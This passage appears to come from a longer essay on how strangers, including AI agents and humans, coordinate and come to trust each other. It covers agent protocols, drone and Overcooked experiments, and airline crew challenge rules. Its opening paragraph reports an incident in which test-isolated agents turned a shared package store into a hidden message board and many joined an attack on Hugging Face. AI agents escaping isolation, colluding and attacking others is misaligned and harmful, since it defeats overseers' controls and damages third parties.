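Agents can also find each other when nobody wants them to. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into an incident in July 2026. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during tests discovered a shared store of software packages and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

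### What agent protocols settle

Companies that want their agents to work with other companies' agents can use a common protocol. The best known is Agent2Agent, which Google announced in 2025. An agent using it publishes an "agent card", a short file listing what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Another agent can find the card, send a task in a standard format, and receive progress reports and results. A related standard, the Model Context Protocol, covers how an agent connects to tools and data.

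This solves a real problem, since two programs that can't exchange messages can't cooperate. But the card is the owner's description of the agent and doesn't prove that the agent is competent or honest. The protocol also doesn't provide a plan, a way to resolve clashes between plans, or shared meanings for the words inside a message. The two Grok 3 agents in the maze could have sent valid Agent2Agent messages about square (1,2) and still meant different squares.

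Agent2Agent gives agents a standard way to state a task and report on it, and leaves them to work out the rest. An airline procedure covers much more, including who does each step and when. Airlines also check that pilots are qualified before they fly. The interface-review rule in the study by Du and colleagues is closer to an airline procedure than Agent2Agent is, because it specifies what triggers a review, who carries it out and what evidence they need.

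*The Collaboration Gap* gives two reasons why protocols alone aren't enough. Nobody can write one for every situation in advance, or force other people's agents to follow it. Airlines have the first problem too, and they deal with it partly by deciding beforehand who is in charge when no procedure fits. The second problem is harder, because an airline can ground a pilot who ignores its procedures, but a company has no such power over another company's agent.

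### One agent, a manager or a team

Since these results show two agents doing worse than one, there is a strong case for using a single agent on small jobs. The features in the coding benchmark change about 52 lines of code on average, so one agent can easily keep track of both, and a second mainly adds the work of coordinating. Even the led teams of May 2026 gained little from the extra agent. They also took longer, because the leader typically kept working for about two minutes after the member had finished.

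Teams look better on bigger projects. Du and colleagues measured how many groups of related requirements each arrangement completed, averaged over three models from 2026. The table also gives the number of tokens used (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes).

| Arrangement | Requirements completed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8.2% | 3.4 million |
| Eight agents with shared work and peer review | 16.0% | 45.2 million |
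| Eight agents with a more structured way of choosing actions | 14.1% | 4.3 million |
| The same, with rules the team writes for itself | 19.8% | 7.3 million |

The first team doubled the single agent's result but used 13 times as many tokens. The structured team did nearly as well with about a quarter more tokens than the single agent. So a team can be worth the extra tokens, but much depends on how it is organised.

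Agents can also take turns. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (June 2026) described a system in which a central program hands out the features and each agent builds on the code that the previous one left. The system passed 50% of a set of coding tasks, compared with 30% for one agent. Taking turns prevents clashing edits, but it also means the agents can't finish sooner by working in parallel.

A central manager also breaks up the job, assigns the parts and changes the plan when something goes wrong. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a manager for mixed groups of people and agents whose members keep changing. The workers don't all need to understand each other, because the manager keeps track of how their tasks fit together. But the manager has to find out what each new worker can do, so it still faces the ad hoc teamwork problem. In tests on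 20 simulated projects, managers based on GPT-5 could reach the goals, respect the constraints or finish quickly, but not reliably do all three together.

A leader can also make the whole team fail. When the May 2026 coding teams that had a leader failed, the combined code wouldn't run in 87% of cases, which usually meant that the leader had not managed to fit the two halves together.

Sometimes a task can't be given to a single agent or to a manager with full access. In the maze study, a model that did well alone had both halves of the map. If the halves belonged to two companies that wouldn't show each other their data, no single agent could have both, and the companies' agents would have to solve the maze together.

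## What happens when an AI agent joins a team of people?

An AI agent can fill a place in a human team, but the people usually have to make allowances for it. In the best-documented experiments, teams of two people and a program scored about as well as teams of three novices, but far worse than teams with an experienced human pilot who passed on information early. In experiments with games, people sometimes disliked an AI partner even when they scored just as well with it as with one they preferred.

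### A program in the pilot's seat

*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared three kinds of team flying a simulated drone. Each team had a navigator, a pilot and a photographer, who communicated only by text chat and had to photograph as many targets as they could. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) gives a fuller account of the same experiment.

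The team has to exchange several messages to get a good photograph. The navigator tells the pilot where the next target is and how high and fast the drone may fly there. The pilot and photographer then agree on a height and speed that suit the camera. Finally, the photographer reports whether the picture is good, so the team can move on. If any message comes late, the drone may circle the target while everybody waits.

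The pilot was a program in ten teams, a novice in another ten, and in the last ten an experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moment. Each team flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. The program was a model of human memory and attention, built well before today's language models. It had a vocabulary of about 58,000 words but often couldn't handle the many ways people phrase things, so before the first mission the researchers gave its teammates templates to adapt their messages to it.

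| Average | Program as pilot | Novice as pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (maximum 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates within the team | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The difference in team score between the first two columns could easily be due to chance (p = 0.178). McNeese and colleagues concluded that teams with the program performed as well as all-human teams over a whole mission but handled each target less efficiently.

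That conclusion slightly overstates how well the program did. In 4 of its 50 missions, it stopped interacting with its teammates even when they wrote to it properly. The researchers treated those scores as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates, which a real crew can't do when a teammate stops responding. Teams with the program also got worse between the first mission and the last, while the experimenter's teams improved over the first four.

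Before it worked with people, the program averaged 889 in 120 test runs with simple software partners, well above the novice pilots. With people it averaged 608. This drop resembles the gap between self-play and cross-play, although the software partners were not copies of the program. Its scores with people also varied about three times as much as the novices' did, even though every team had the same program. Some of that variation presumably comes from the breakdowns, and some from how well each pair of people worked with it.

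The experimenter's teams are the most useful comparison. In *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2019), the experimenter imitated a program and used only a limited range of messages. A pilot can therefore help a team a great deal without fluent conversation. But the experimenter also flew better than the other pilots, so good timing can't be the only reason those teams did well.

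All 30 teams had the same three roles, so the experiment can't show whether clear roles helped. They probably did, because the program could do its own job without working out who was responsible for the camera.

### Did the people share less?

The researchers thought the teamwork was weaker mainly because the program could identify what it needed but didn't anticipate what the others needed. It tended to wait. They also suspected that the people picked up its habits and began to volunteer less information too.

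The published counts are only weak evidence for this second idea, because they cover whole teams and don't separate the program's messages from the people's. Suppose the three members of a novice team sent about the same number of status updates. A pilot who sent none would then lower the average from 19.3 to about 12.9. The teams with the program averaged 14.9, so a quiet pilot could account for the whole drop even if the people behaved no differently.

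The number of questions a team asks is also hard to interpret. Teams with a novice pilot asked about each other's status 14.2 times in the first mission and 7.4 times in the last, as one would expect from people learning to share information before being asked. Teams with the program asked 5.5 times in the first and 5.8 in the last. Cooke and colleagues took this as a sign that these teams weren't learning to anticipate. But the teams with the program asked few questions from the start, so they had much less room to cut back. They repeated requests more often than the other teams, which suggests that some of their messages went unanswered.

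The problem was clearest when something unexpected happened. During the missions, the researchers added targets that weren't in the plan. The odds that a team dealt with one were about four times as high with the experimenter as with a novice, and about seven times as high as with the program. Demir and colleagues found that teams with the program also coordinated significantly less at these moments than all-human teams, which they attributed to the lack of anticipation. That is reasonable, but teams with the program dealt with only slightly fewer of these targets than teams with a novice, and the difference wasn't significant.

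### Practising with a more forthcoming teammate

A later experiment gives better evidence that one member's habits can spread. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) used the same drone task with 30 teams. The navigator and photographer believed the pilot was a program, but it was a person in another room following a script.

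Ten teams had ordinary training. Another ten trained for one 40-minute mission with a more forthcoming pilot that waited only 20 seconds before sending or requesting important information, compared with 60 seconds in the other groups. The last ten teams heard that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and saw it respond late during training. Afterwards, every team flew five missions with a pilot that followed the standard script.

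Teams that had practised with the forthcoming pilot volunteered more information per request than the other two groups. The pilot now behaved the same way with every team, so the difference must have come from the people. The teams that had practised with the forthcoming pilot also photographed targets more efficiently than teams with ordinary training. But their training included slides encouraging people to share essential information, so the pilot's example may not be the only cause. The efficiency test also appears to have treated more than 900 results for individual targets as independent, although they came from only 30 teams.

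The training helped when the pilot itself malfunctioned, for example by repeatedly asking for something it had already received. People who were used to exchanging messages with the pilot may have noticed sooner that its replies made no sense, but the experiment didn't test this. The training made no difference when equipment failed, for example when the photographer's screen lost its flight data. The researchers had expected it to help there because teammates would pass on the missing figures.

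Johnson, Demir and colleagues found in *Training and verbal communications in human autonomy teaming* that teams with this training volunteered information more often than the others, though the advantage seemed to shrink over time.

The warning about the pilot's limitations worked less well as a briefing. It kept people's stated trust in the pilot steadier on one question, but their teams did no better than those with ordinary training. This doesn't show that briefings about AI teammates are useless, because the warning mostly prepared people for the pilot to be unreliable. A pilot briefing a new colleague would be more specific, for example about which messages the program tends to misread and what to send when that happens.

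These results show how people respond to a teammate they think is a program. No AI took part, so the results also don't quite show that early, unprompted updates transfer to teams with AI. Repeating the experiment with a real program would be fairly easy, since it can be given the script.

### When people only think their teammate is a program

People's beliefs about a teammate can change how they treat it, regardless of how it behaves. In an earlier experiment with the drone task, Cooke and colleagues gave 20 teams of strangers a human pilot in a separate room. They told half the teams that the pilot was a person working off-site and the other half that it was a program.

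The two groups performed about equally well. People who thought their pilot was a program rated it as a better team member and were more eager to work with it again. They also found the last mission less demanding. A likely reason is that they judged the pilot by a lower standard. Understanding a badly spelled message is more impressive in a program than in a person.

They also made more suggestions to their teammates (696 against 511). Cooke and colleagues took this as a sign that people want more control over a machine than over a person. This is plausible, but the overall difference could easily be chance (p = 0.45), and the pattern across missions was only slightly more convincing (p = 0.108).

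The deception may not have worked very well either. Of those who were told the pilot was a program, 90% said yes when asked afterwards whether they had ever suspected it was human. The question itself suggests that the pilot was human, so nobody knows how many had suspected it before being asked. If many had, the true effect of believing that a teammate is an AI could be larger than the experiment found.

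### Cooking with a stranger

Games let a person play with many AI partners in one sitting. In a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup. The cooks can't stand on the same square, so a partner who chooses a different route may block the way.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and Ho, 2019) introduced this game as a test of how well AI agents work with people. Agents trained with copies of themselves played very well together, but when paired with a model that imitated human players, they did significantly worse than agents trained to play with that model. The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker. Carroll and colleagues found that the better agents gained by adapting to how the person played.

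The weaker result with real people matters because testing with an imitation is much cheaper. The imitation repeats the habits of past players, while a person may notice after a minute that the agent always goes clockwise and start doing the same. The person may then be responsible for some of the coordination that seems to come from the agent. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, a study from November 2026, still reports results with such imitations, so its scores don't measure how well agents coordinate with real people.

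In 2021, Strouse and colleagues trained an agent with varied artificial partners and no human data. People scored higher with this agent than with the alternatives, and they also preferred it. This suggests that an agent can prepare for human strangers without practising with people.

Later studies have mostly kept the same design, in which each person plays with several agents and rates them. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) had 40 people play six rounds, each with a different agent, in random order. In *CooT* (2025), each person played with seven agents in each of three kitchens. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) gave people two 40-second rounds with each agent and then asked, among other things, whether it had followed their lead and whether it had often blocked them.

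These short meetings suit a question about strangers, but by the sixth agent, a person knows the kitchen and the controls well and may have picked up habits from the first five. A random order spreads this advantage across the agents, which keeps the comparison between them fair. The comparison still doesn't show how a person who has never played would manage with any of them. Eighty seconds is also too short to show whether a pair that starts badly would soon improve.

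### Good scores with a partner nobody likes

The clearest case of people's preferences not matching team scores comes from the card game Hanabi. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play with two agents without knowing which was which. One agent followed rules people had written, and the other was trained with Other-Play, the method that discourages arbitrary conventions.

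The scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based agent. They thought it was a better teammate, understood it better and trusted it more, and they generally viewed the learned agent negatively.

A hint in Hanabi is useful only if the partner understands why the player gave it. An agent that follows rules written by people tends to give hints for reasons people expect, so its hint about a red card probably means that the card is worth playing. The learned agent's hints may have made sense to a partner trained the same way, but a person could infer less from them. Discouraging arbitrary conventions doesn't make an agent's remaining habits familiar to human players.

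With only 29 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference in scores. It still shows that a team's score doesn't measure what its members think of each other. Disliking a partner has no consequences in a laboratory, because the session ends after a few games, but at work, people who can't follow an agent's reasoning may stop giving it important tasks, however skilled it is.

The drone experiment on people's beliefs about the pilot and the Hanabi study together suggest being careful with satisfaction ratings, because in both, how much people liked a pilot or agent didn't match how well it performed. In the drone experiment, people liked an ordinary human pilot more when they thought the pilot was a program, and in the Hanabi study, they disliked a learned agent that scored about as well as its rival.

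### Telling people what the agent needs to know

An agent that has to guess a person's goal can do its job sooner if the person makes that goal obvious. *Reasoning about Human Behavior in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Suriadinata, Macke and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people do this for a program they have just met.

Each of 45 people played a worker who had to walk to one of several workstations. The program played a fetcher and had to bring the right tool without being told which station the worker was heading for. When the worker made a move that didn't fit a station, the program sharply lowered the probability it gave that station. If no move suited all the stations still in question, it waited.

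Suppose one station is up and to the right of the worker, and another is down and to the right. If the worker is going to the upper station and walks up first, then right, the fetcher knows immediately where to go. Walking right first is the same distance, but it keeps the fetcher guessing.

Suriadinata and colleagues gave 15 people basic instructions. Another 15 also read that the fetcher would have to infer their goal from their actions, and that they could win a bonus for finishing in few steps. There was no significant difference in how early the two groups revealed the goal (p = 0.92). The last 15 had the same information and bonus, but also read that their main objective was to help the fetcher work out the goal in as few moves as possible. They revealed it significantly sooner than the people with basic instructions (p = 0.01).

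So people who knew the agent was guessing still needed to be told to do something about it. A newcomer in pick-up basketball makes simple early runs because she can see her teammates trying to work out how she plays, but a person at a keyboard may not think of a program as watching them.

The paper is inconsistent about how common helpful routes were. It describes most people as revealing their goal as early as possible, but in its counts for the 14 simpler layouts, people did so in only 162 of 630 games. In another 389, they took a shortest route that was not the most revealing one. Either way, there was plenty of room to improve, and adding two sentences to the instructions achieved some of that improvement.

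In these experiments, these instructions came closest to a successful briefing. They told people how to help the agent, whereas the warning that Johnson and colleagues gave their drone teams described the agent's weaknesses.

### Language models as workmates

Language models don't have the most obvious problem of the program in the drone experiments, because people can write to them however they like. In two large trials published in 2025, people worked with versions of GPT-4, which are now far behind the best models.

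Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly paired more than 2,000 people with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements in a shared workspace. Pairs with an agent wrote better text, and pairs of people chose better images. Once published, the advertisements from both kinds of pair did about equally well. Pairs with an agent produced more per person, but this measure favours them because it doesn't count the agent.

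People with an agent also sent more messages about the content and fewer social ones, and they edited less of the text themselves. They had moved towards giving the agent instructions and leaving it to carry them out. This is a sensible way to use an agent that writes quickly, but it is closer to supervising than to the give-and-take between a pilot and a photographer.

In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without a language model. People alone with the model did about as well as pairs without it. The model replaced some of what a human colleague would have contributed, but it did so by answering questions, with no role of its own and no duty to speak up.

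The two trials show that people can get useful work out of a language model at a first meeting. But neither trial varied how the person and the model began, so they don't show whether a briefing, a fixed role or unprompted updates would have helped. Researchers could connect the trials to the research on flight crews by instructing half of the agents to state their plan and ask for the person's constraints before starting, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the results.

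### An AI coach

An AI system can also help a team without doing any of its work. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) built Socratic, a coach that watches a team, works out what each member is trying to do, and interrupts when their plans don't fit together.

The coach first learned from 40 people who performed two tasks with a robot partner on a website and reported where they were heading. In one task, the person and the robot carried three heavy boxes to a truck and had to lift each one together. In the other, they rescued seven flood victims, sometimes by splitting up and sometimes by repairing a bridge together. Neither partner could see the whole map or send messages.

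During a task, the coach estimates from everybody's moves which plan each member is probably following. Let $g(\hat{x})$ be the score it expects if they continue with those plans, and $g(x^*)$ the score it expects if both follow the best shared plan. The coach interrupts only if

$$g(x^*) - g(\hat{x}) > c + \delta,$$

where $c$ is the cost of an interruption and $\delta$ is an extra margin. With the boxes, $c$ was 1 and $\delta$ was 5, so the coach spoke up only when it expected to save more than six steps. It then paused the task and recommended, for example, which box to lift next. The person could ignore the advice.

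Seo and colleagues randomly assigned 60 new people to work with or without the coach. In the box task, coached pairs scored an average of 90.8 and uncoached pairs 78.6. Coached pairs lost one point each time the coach interrupted, which happened 3.9 times on average. Without that deduction, the scores correspond to about 55 steps for coached pairs and about 71 for uncoached pairs. In the flood task, the coach interrupted 2.3 times on average, and coached pairs rescued 6.1 of the seven victims, compared with 5.3 for uncoached pairs.

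The box result is fairly convincing, but the flood result is less so. The published p-values appear to count each person's three test runs separately. If each person were counted once and the spread in scores stayed the same, the p-value for the flood task would be about 0.06.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from coaching, because the coach could see the entire map and neither teammate could. A person who can't see that the robot has gone to the second box will benefit from a message telling them to go there. This doesn't make the result unrealistic, since human coaches also see more of the pitch than their players. But a trial that gave some people the whole map and no coach would show whether the advice added anything.

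People rated the coach 3.8 out of 5 for the box task and 3.3 for the flood task. The main complaint was timing. One person said a suggestion came a bit late and wasted a few moves. People seem to have minded the interruptions less than the delay, perhaps because the coach seldom interrupted.

Every team in this trial was one person and a robot whose behaviour the researchers had programmed. The trial therefore shows that a coach can help a person work with an unfamiliar machine. Two people would be harder to coach, since the coach would have to interpret both people's behaviour and either could ignore its advice.

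### When only one side can read the other

In several of these studies, programs are getting better at predicting people, but people get little help in predicting programs. Seo and colleagues' coach estimated where each person was heading from a few moves. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* measures how well an agent predicts its partner by checking, at every step of the game, where the agent expects the partner to be next. Researchers can't ask a person the same question hundreds of times without ruining the game, so the agent's predictions are easier to measure and improve than the person's.

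Even a capable team can suffer when the agent can predict its partner but the partner can't predict the agent. Suppose an agent in the kitchen correctly predicts that its partner will fetch an onion, and so goes for a dish. The partner doesn't know this and turns back to get the dish too, so they collide. Two human strangers have the same problem at first, but they can usually solve it because each has a rough idea of how people behave and can see from the other's face or hesitation that something has gone wrong.

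One remedy is to show people what the agent is about to do. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) added arrows to the Overcooked kitchen that mark the agent's predicted next moves. If the arrows point right, right and then up, the person can guess that the agent is taking its onion to the top-left pot. The arrows help the person in the same way that the simple early run helps a teammate in basketball, and the agent doesn't have to change how it plays.

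Agents can also change without people noticing. A company may replace the model behind an agent while keeping its name and appearance, and the new version may behave differently, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Hayler and colleagues' game with the light. Even two versions trained in the same way can differ. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* drew each person's partner from five training runs of the same method, so that one run's quirks would not decide the result.

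A person may spend three months learning when an agent needs reminding, only for the agent to change overnight and become a stranger again. This could be worse than working with someone new, because people check a new colleague's work but stop checking the work of one they know, and they may not realize the agent has changed. Pilots know when they are moving to a different aircraft, and they receive pages of notes on how it differs from the last one.

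None of these experiments measured how much an update harms a team's performance. A trial could let people practise with one version of an agent, then switch half of them to a new version while keeping everything else on the screen the same. Only some of those switched should be told about the change. If the new version works better alone but the team's score drops, the loss comes from habits people have to unlearn. If a short note about the changes removes most of that loss, companies should send one with every update.

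## When is it safe to rely on a teammate just met?

Strangers can usually rely on each other for work they have been tested on, as long as they keep checking for certain kinds of mistake. Airline pilots, for example, trust an unknown colleague's training every day, but they also have rules for when to question that colleague and when to take over. AI agents have no credential as good as a pilot's licence, and first impressions of them are a poor guide to how well they work.

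### Trusting the role

Trust normally grows slowly, as people take small risks with each other and see what happens. A temporary team doesn't have time for this. Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996) argued in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* that members of such teams often behave as if they already trusted each other, which they called swift trust. Each member presumes that the others are there because they have the right experience, and that nobody needs to verify it.

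Kramer, one of the originators of swift trust theory, later said that people who rely on a teammate they have just met trust "the system of expertise" more than the person (quoted in Thompson, 2014, *Swift trust*, a review for Canada's defence research agency). A first officer who trusts an unknown captain is mainly trusting the airline's instructors and examiners.

Thompson also lists the conditions that Meyerson and colleagues thought would produce swift trust. The task should be complex, unusual and important, with a clear goal and a deadline. The members should have little or no history together and not expect to meet again. They should have clear roles and different skills, and recognise that the team needs all of them. The leader should be someone they respect, who visibly chose them, understands what each member contributes and gives them a common purpose.

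An airline crew meets only some of these conditions. The roles are very clear, but most flights are routine, and the captain usually doesn't choose the first officer. Thompson points out that the theory doesn't specify which conditions are essential or how long a team can last and still count as temporary. One of the theory's own examples is film directors who keep hiring the same experts, so they are no longer strangers after the first film. The conditions are therefore more useful as a list of things that probably help than as a test of whether trust will form.

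Meyerson and colleagues didn't expect swift trust where people depend on each other heavily and the risks are very high, because there is "too little data for too high stakes". Landing an airliner in fog seems to fit that description. Airlines give pilots more data about each other through calls, replies and cross-checks, so that the pilots don't have to rely on trust alone.

It is also unclear how well swift trust survives disappointment. Meyerson and colleagues expected it to withstand small disappointments, partly because busy people look for evidence that their first judgement was right. But that habit could also make them miss a colleague's mistakes. *Communication and Trust in Global Virtual Teams*, which reports case studies of teams whose members worked together by computer from different countries, found that swift trust seemed "very fragile and temporal". Those members had to judge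 each other mostly from messages, so trust may last longer between people who share a cockpit. Wildman and colleagues write that existing research does not clearly show how members of swift-starting teams come to trust the team.

### Soldiers who test each other

The best-known field study, *Cohesion during military operations* (Ben-Shalom, Lehrer and Ben-Ari, 2005), observed Israeli combat units during the Al-Aqsa Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. The army put these units together for short periods from parts of different branches, and their soldiers generally had no common background. The researchers reported that this did not make the units fight less effectively, and they thought swift trust was an important reason.

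Observation alone can't establish whether mixing units did any harm or whether the soldiers coped because they trusted each other. To test the first, the army would have had to send comparable intact units on similar missions. Testing the second would have required measuring trust separately from success, since soldiers who have just done well together will probably say that they trusted each other.

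*Effective Cooperation Between Strangers in Unexpected and Dangerous Situations* (Olsen, 2018) reports that soldiers first judged newcomers by the reputation of the kind of unit they came from. Reputation wasn't enough for them to work together, so they also tested each other. One company commander described asking a newcomer what he could do and then studying him. Others treated even the way a tank commander parked his tanks as a test before they trusted him with anything more sensitive.

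A newcomer who fails a test like this does almost no harm, but the test may measure the wrong thing. The US Army's COHORT company, for example, kept untidy quarters but moved quickly, so a visitor who judged it by its quarters would have trusted it too little.

Olsen reports a 2011 study of Scandinavian officers by Hyllengren and colleagues, which found that leadership was the most important factor in whether swift trust formed in critical situations. Officers were more likely to trust leaders who encouraged others to contribute ideas or who stayed calm. The study concerns what makes people trust a leader, so it can't show whether those leaders deserved trust or whether their groups performed better. Calmness can mislead, because a captain who has stopped noticing things may also look calm.

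First impressions form very fast. In an experiment that Olsen cites, people who saw a face for a tenth of a second judged its trustworthiness much as people did with unlimited time. But both groups could have been equally wrong about whom to trust.

People can also trust too little. Thompson describes interviews with Canadians who served in Afghanistan, where soldiers and civilian officials had to work together. Some soldiers took the civilians' youth as a sign that they lacked expertise. The civilians felt they had to prove themselves before the soldiers would listen, so the mission presumably lost some good advice in the meantime.

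### Mistakes that nobody challenged

In its 1994 study of 37 accidents, which also examined first flights together, the NTSB identified 302 errors by crew members. Seventy of these, spread across 31 of the accidents, were failures to monitor or challenge someone else's error. In 53 of the 70 cases, the NTSB considered the uncorrected error a cause of the accident. In one, the captain didn't realize that the aircraft was running out of fuel, and the first officer didn't voice his concern in time.

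The investigators usually couldn't tell whether a pilot had missed a colleague's error or had noticed it and kept quiet. This matters because a pilot who missed the error needs fewer distractions or better displays, while one who kept quiet needs a reason to speak.

The kinds of error that went unchallenged can help show when it is safe to rely on a new teammate. The table includes only cases where the NTSB had enough evidence that nobody challenged the error, so the true shares may be higher.

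| Type of error | Total | Known to have gone unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying to the wrong target, such as descending too soon | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Poor decisions, such as continuing a bad approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Poor control of the aircraft | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Breaches of procedure, such as a missing call | 73 | 11 | 15% |

Breaches of procedure are easy to point out because both pilots know the procedure. Whether a decision is poor is more a matter of opinion, and questioning it can look like a challenge to the captain's authority. Of the 28 unchallenged decisions, 20 were also failures to act. When a captain carries on with a bad approach, there may be no particular moment when this becomes a mistake, so the first officer can keep hoping that the captain is about to correct it.

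These figures don't show how often pilots fail to check each other. If a first officer catches an error and the aircraft lands safely, the flight never enters the accident record. The review therefore contains far more failed checks than a random sample of flights would.

### When the captain is flying

The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents, although pilots usually take turns, each flying about half the time. The NTSB drew no conclusion from this. *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents* (Becker and Ayton, 2024) examines the same pattern in a much larger set of events from 2000 to 2020. The captain was flying in 597 (71%) of the 841 events for which the pilot flying could be identified, including 163 (80%) of the 204 in which the aircraft was destroyed or damaged beyond repair.

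One likely reason is that when the captain flies, the junior pilot has to correct the senior one. The captain also has to control the aircraft and make decisions at the same time. But captains may choose to fly in difficult conditions, which could themselves explain the accidents.

Becker and Ayton partly addressed this. They looked at 30 collisions with birds or other animals, which should happen equally often whoever is flying, and found that the captain was flying in 14. This supports the assumption that pilots share ordinary flights about equally. It is weaker evidence about storms, when captains might fly more than their share. Captains took control in 52 of the 55 announced mid-flight changes. But even if every flight on which the captain was flying after a change were counted as the first officer's, captains would still have been flying in 490 of the 841 events, or 58%.

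The NTSB had also set aside accidents in which the weather, a change of control or errors made on the ground might explain why the captain was flying. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If each pilot were equally likely to be flying, the captain would be flying in 13 or more of 15 accidents only about 0.4% of the time. So difficult conditions probably don't explain the whole pattern. Boss's review of 50 American accidents found no such link, but it was much smaller than Becker and Ayton's.

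### Authority and good manners

Foushee describes a more direct test that Harper, Kidera and Cullen carried out at a major airline in 1971. During simulated landings in bad weather, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated, meaning they still looked well but no longer flew properly. About a quarter of the flights hit the ground because the first officer didn't take control.

A real accident in 1979 followed a similar course. The captain of a commuter aircraft apparently became incapacitated, and the first officer didn't take over. The captain was a vice-president of the company, and the first officer was a new hire still on probation. The captain also had a history of not acknowledging what colleagues said, so his silence that day may not have seemed unusual.

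First officers may hesitate to correct even a friendly captain. Foushee quotes a first officer whose captain climbed past the altitude air traffic control had assigned, where another aircraft might have been. The first officer mentioned it too quietly, then said it again and pointed at the altimeter. He described the captain as "very approachable" and said he had no real reason to hold back. He blamed a habit, common among first officers, of double-checking everything before speaking to a captain. Foushee suggests that pilots learn this habit from difficult captains and keep it with pleasant ones.

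Under United Airlines' "two-communication" rule, a pilot should suspect that a colleague is incapacitated if the colleague doesn't respond properly to two remarks, or to a single remark about a serious departure from procedure or the planned flight path. *Order in the Cockpit* (Pope, 1988) reports that most airlines' flight managers added that the other pilot should then take control if safety was at risk. The rule makes it easier for a first officer to ask a second time and then take over, because doing so follows a procedure and doesn't require accusing the captain of anything.

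Pope imagines how this could still go wrong. A captain might recover just as the first officer grabs the controls, remember neither remark, and refuse to let go. Or a healthy captain might wander off course without explaining why, and sneer "Of course!" when the first officer asks, "Are you all right, sir?" That answer shows only that the captain can talk, so the first officer would learn more by asking whether the captain knows they are off course. To avoid a fight over the controls, some managers softened the rule so that the other pilot should only "be prepared" to take command.

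Later simulator results were much better than those of 1971. *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter in the medical manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), reports a British airline's 1984 study of more than 1,300 simulated cases of subtle incapacitation. Of the roughly 800 cases where nothing else serious went wrong, only about 1 in 400 ended in a crash.

That is a hundred times better than one in four, and ICAO had begun to require training for incapacitation in the 1970s. But we can't credit the training with all of the improvement. The British pilots knew they were taking a routine check and may have expected something of the kind, and the two studies used different scenarios. For this reason, ICAO assumes in its calculations that 1 in 100 real incapacitations at a critical moment would lead to a fatal accident.

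Training seems to help less when the captain is conscious but mistaken. According to ICAO's manual, it has been very effective against physical incapacitation but appears less effective against mental incapacitation. Teamwork training became compulsory for pilots in 1995, yet Becker and Ayton found that the share of events with the captain flying rose between 2000 and 2020. A first officer can follow a definite rule when the captain goes silent, but still has to judge who is right when the captain is talking and they disagree.

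Practice may be part of the answer. The NTSB wanted pilots to practise challenging each other in realistic simulations. It noted that an ordinary session may not give them the chance, because the pilot who is flying might not make any mistakes.

Airlines can also assign checking to the person who will find it easiest to object. Becker and Ayton mention a major European airline where the first officer flew most of the approach while the captain monitored. They also cite a simulator study of 62 pilots, only about half of whom abandoned a landing when company rules required it. Among the pilots who were monitoring, captains were significantly more likely than first officers to abandon the landing.

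### What a licence, a rank or a uniform certifies

A licence lets a pilot rely on a stranger because someone else has already checked some of the stranger's skills. At the time of the NTSB's review, American airline captains took a proficiency check every six months and first officers every year. Pilots also had to qualify separately for each position and type of aircraft. Anyone who failed had to show they met the standard before flying again.

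A licence certifies that a pilot recently met a minimum standard in a particular job, but not that the pilot is rested or much better than the minimum. The NTSB had test records for both pilots in 15 accidents. Seven of the captains and five of the first officers had failed at least one earlier test. The NTSB drew no conclusion from this because it had no comparable figures for pilots who hadn't had accidents.

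Thompson divides trustworthiness into competence, adherence to important principles, and concern for others. Licences mainly certify competence. People tend to infer too much from rank, since they rate a higher-ranking pilot as better even at things unrelated to flying.

A uniform is useful evidence only if impostors can't easily get one. The terrorist who murdered 69 people at a youth camp on the Norwegian island of Utøya in 2011 was disguised as a police officer. When the real police set out for the island, their boat's engine failed, and a local man and his girlfriend took four of them there in the couple's boat. The couple had no credentials, but the police could see that their boat worked, and the man knew where to land.

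AI agents have several possible substitutes for a licence. Benchmark scores are the most common, but most of them measure how well an agent works alone. The maze and robot soccer tests showed that a program can do well alone or in its usual team and still do badly with a new partner. A good score is therefore evidence that an agent can do a job, but not that it will do the job well with others.

An identity credential, such as a secure login, can show which company runs an agent, so somebody is responsible if something goes wrong. But neither the credential nor an agent card shows that the agent is competent. Companies can replace the model behind an agent, so a useful credential would also have to specify the version, much as a pilot's qualification specifies the type of aircraft.

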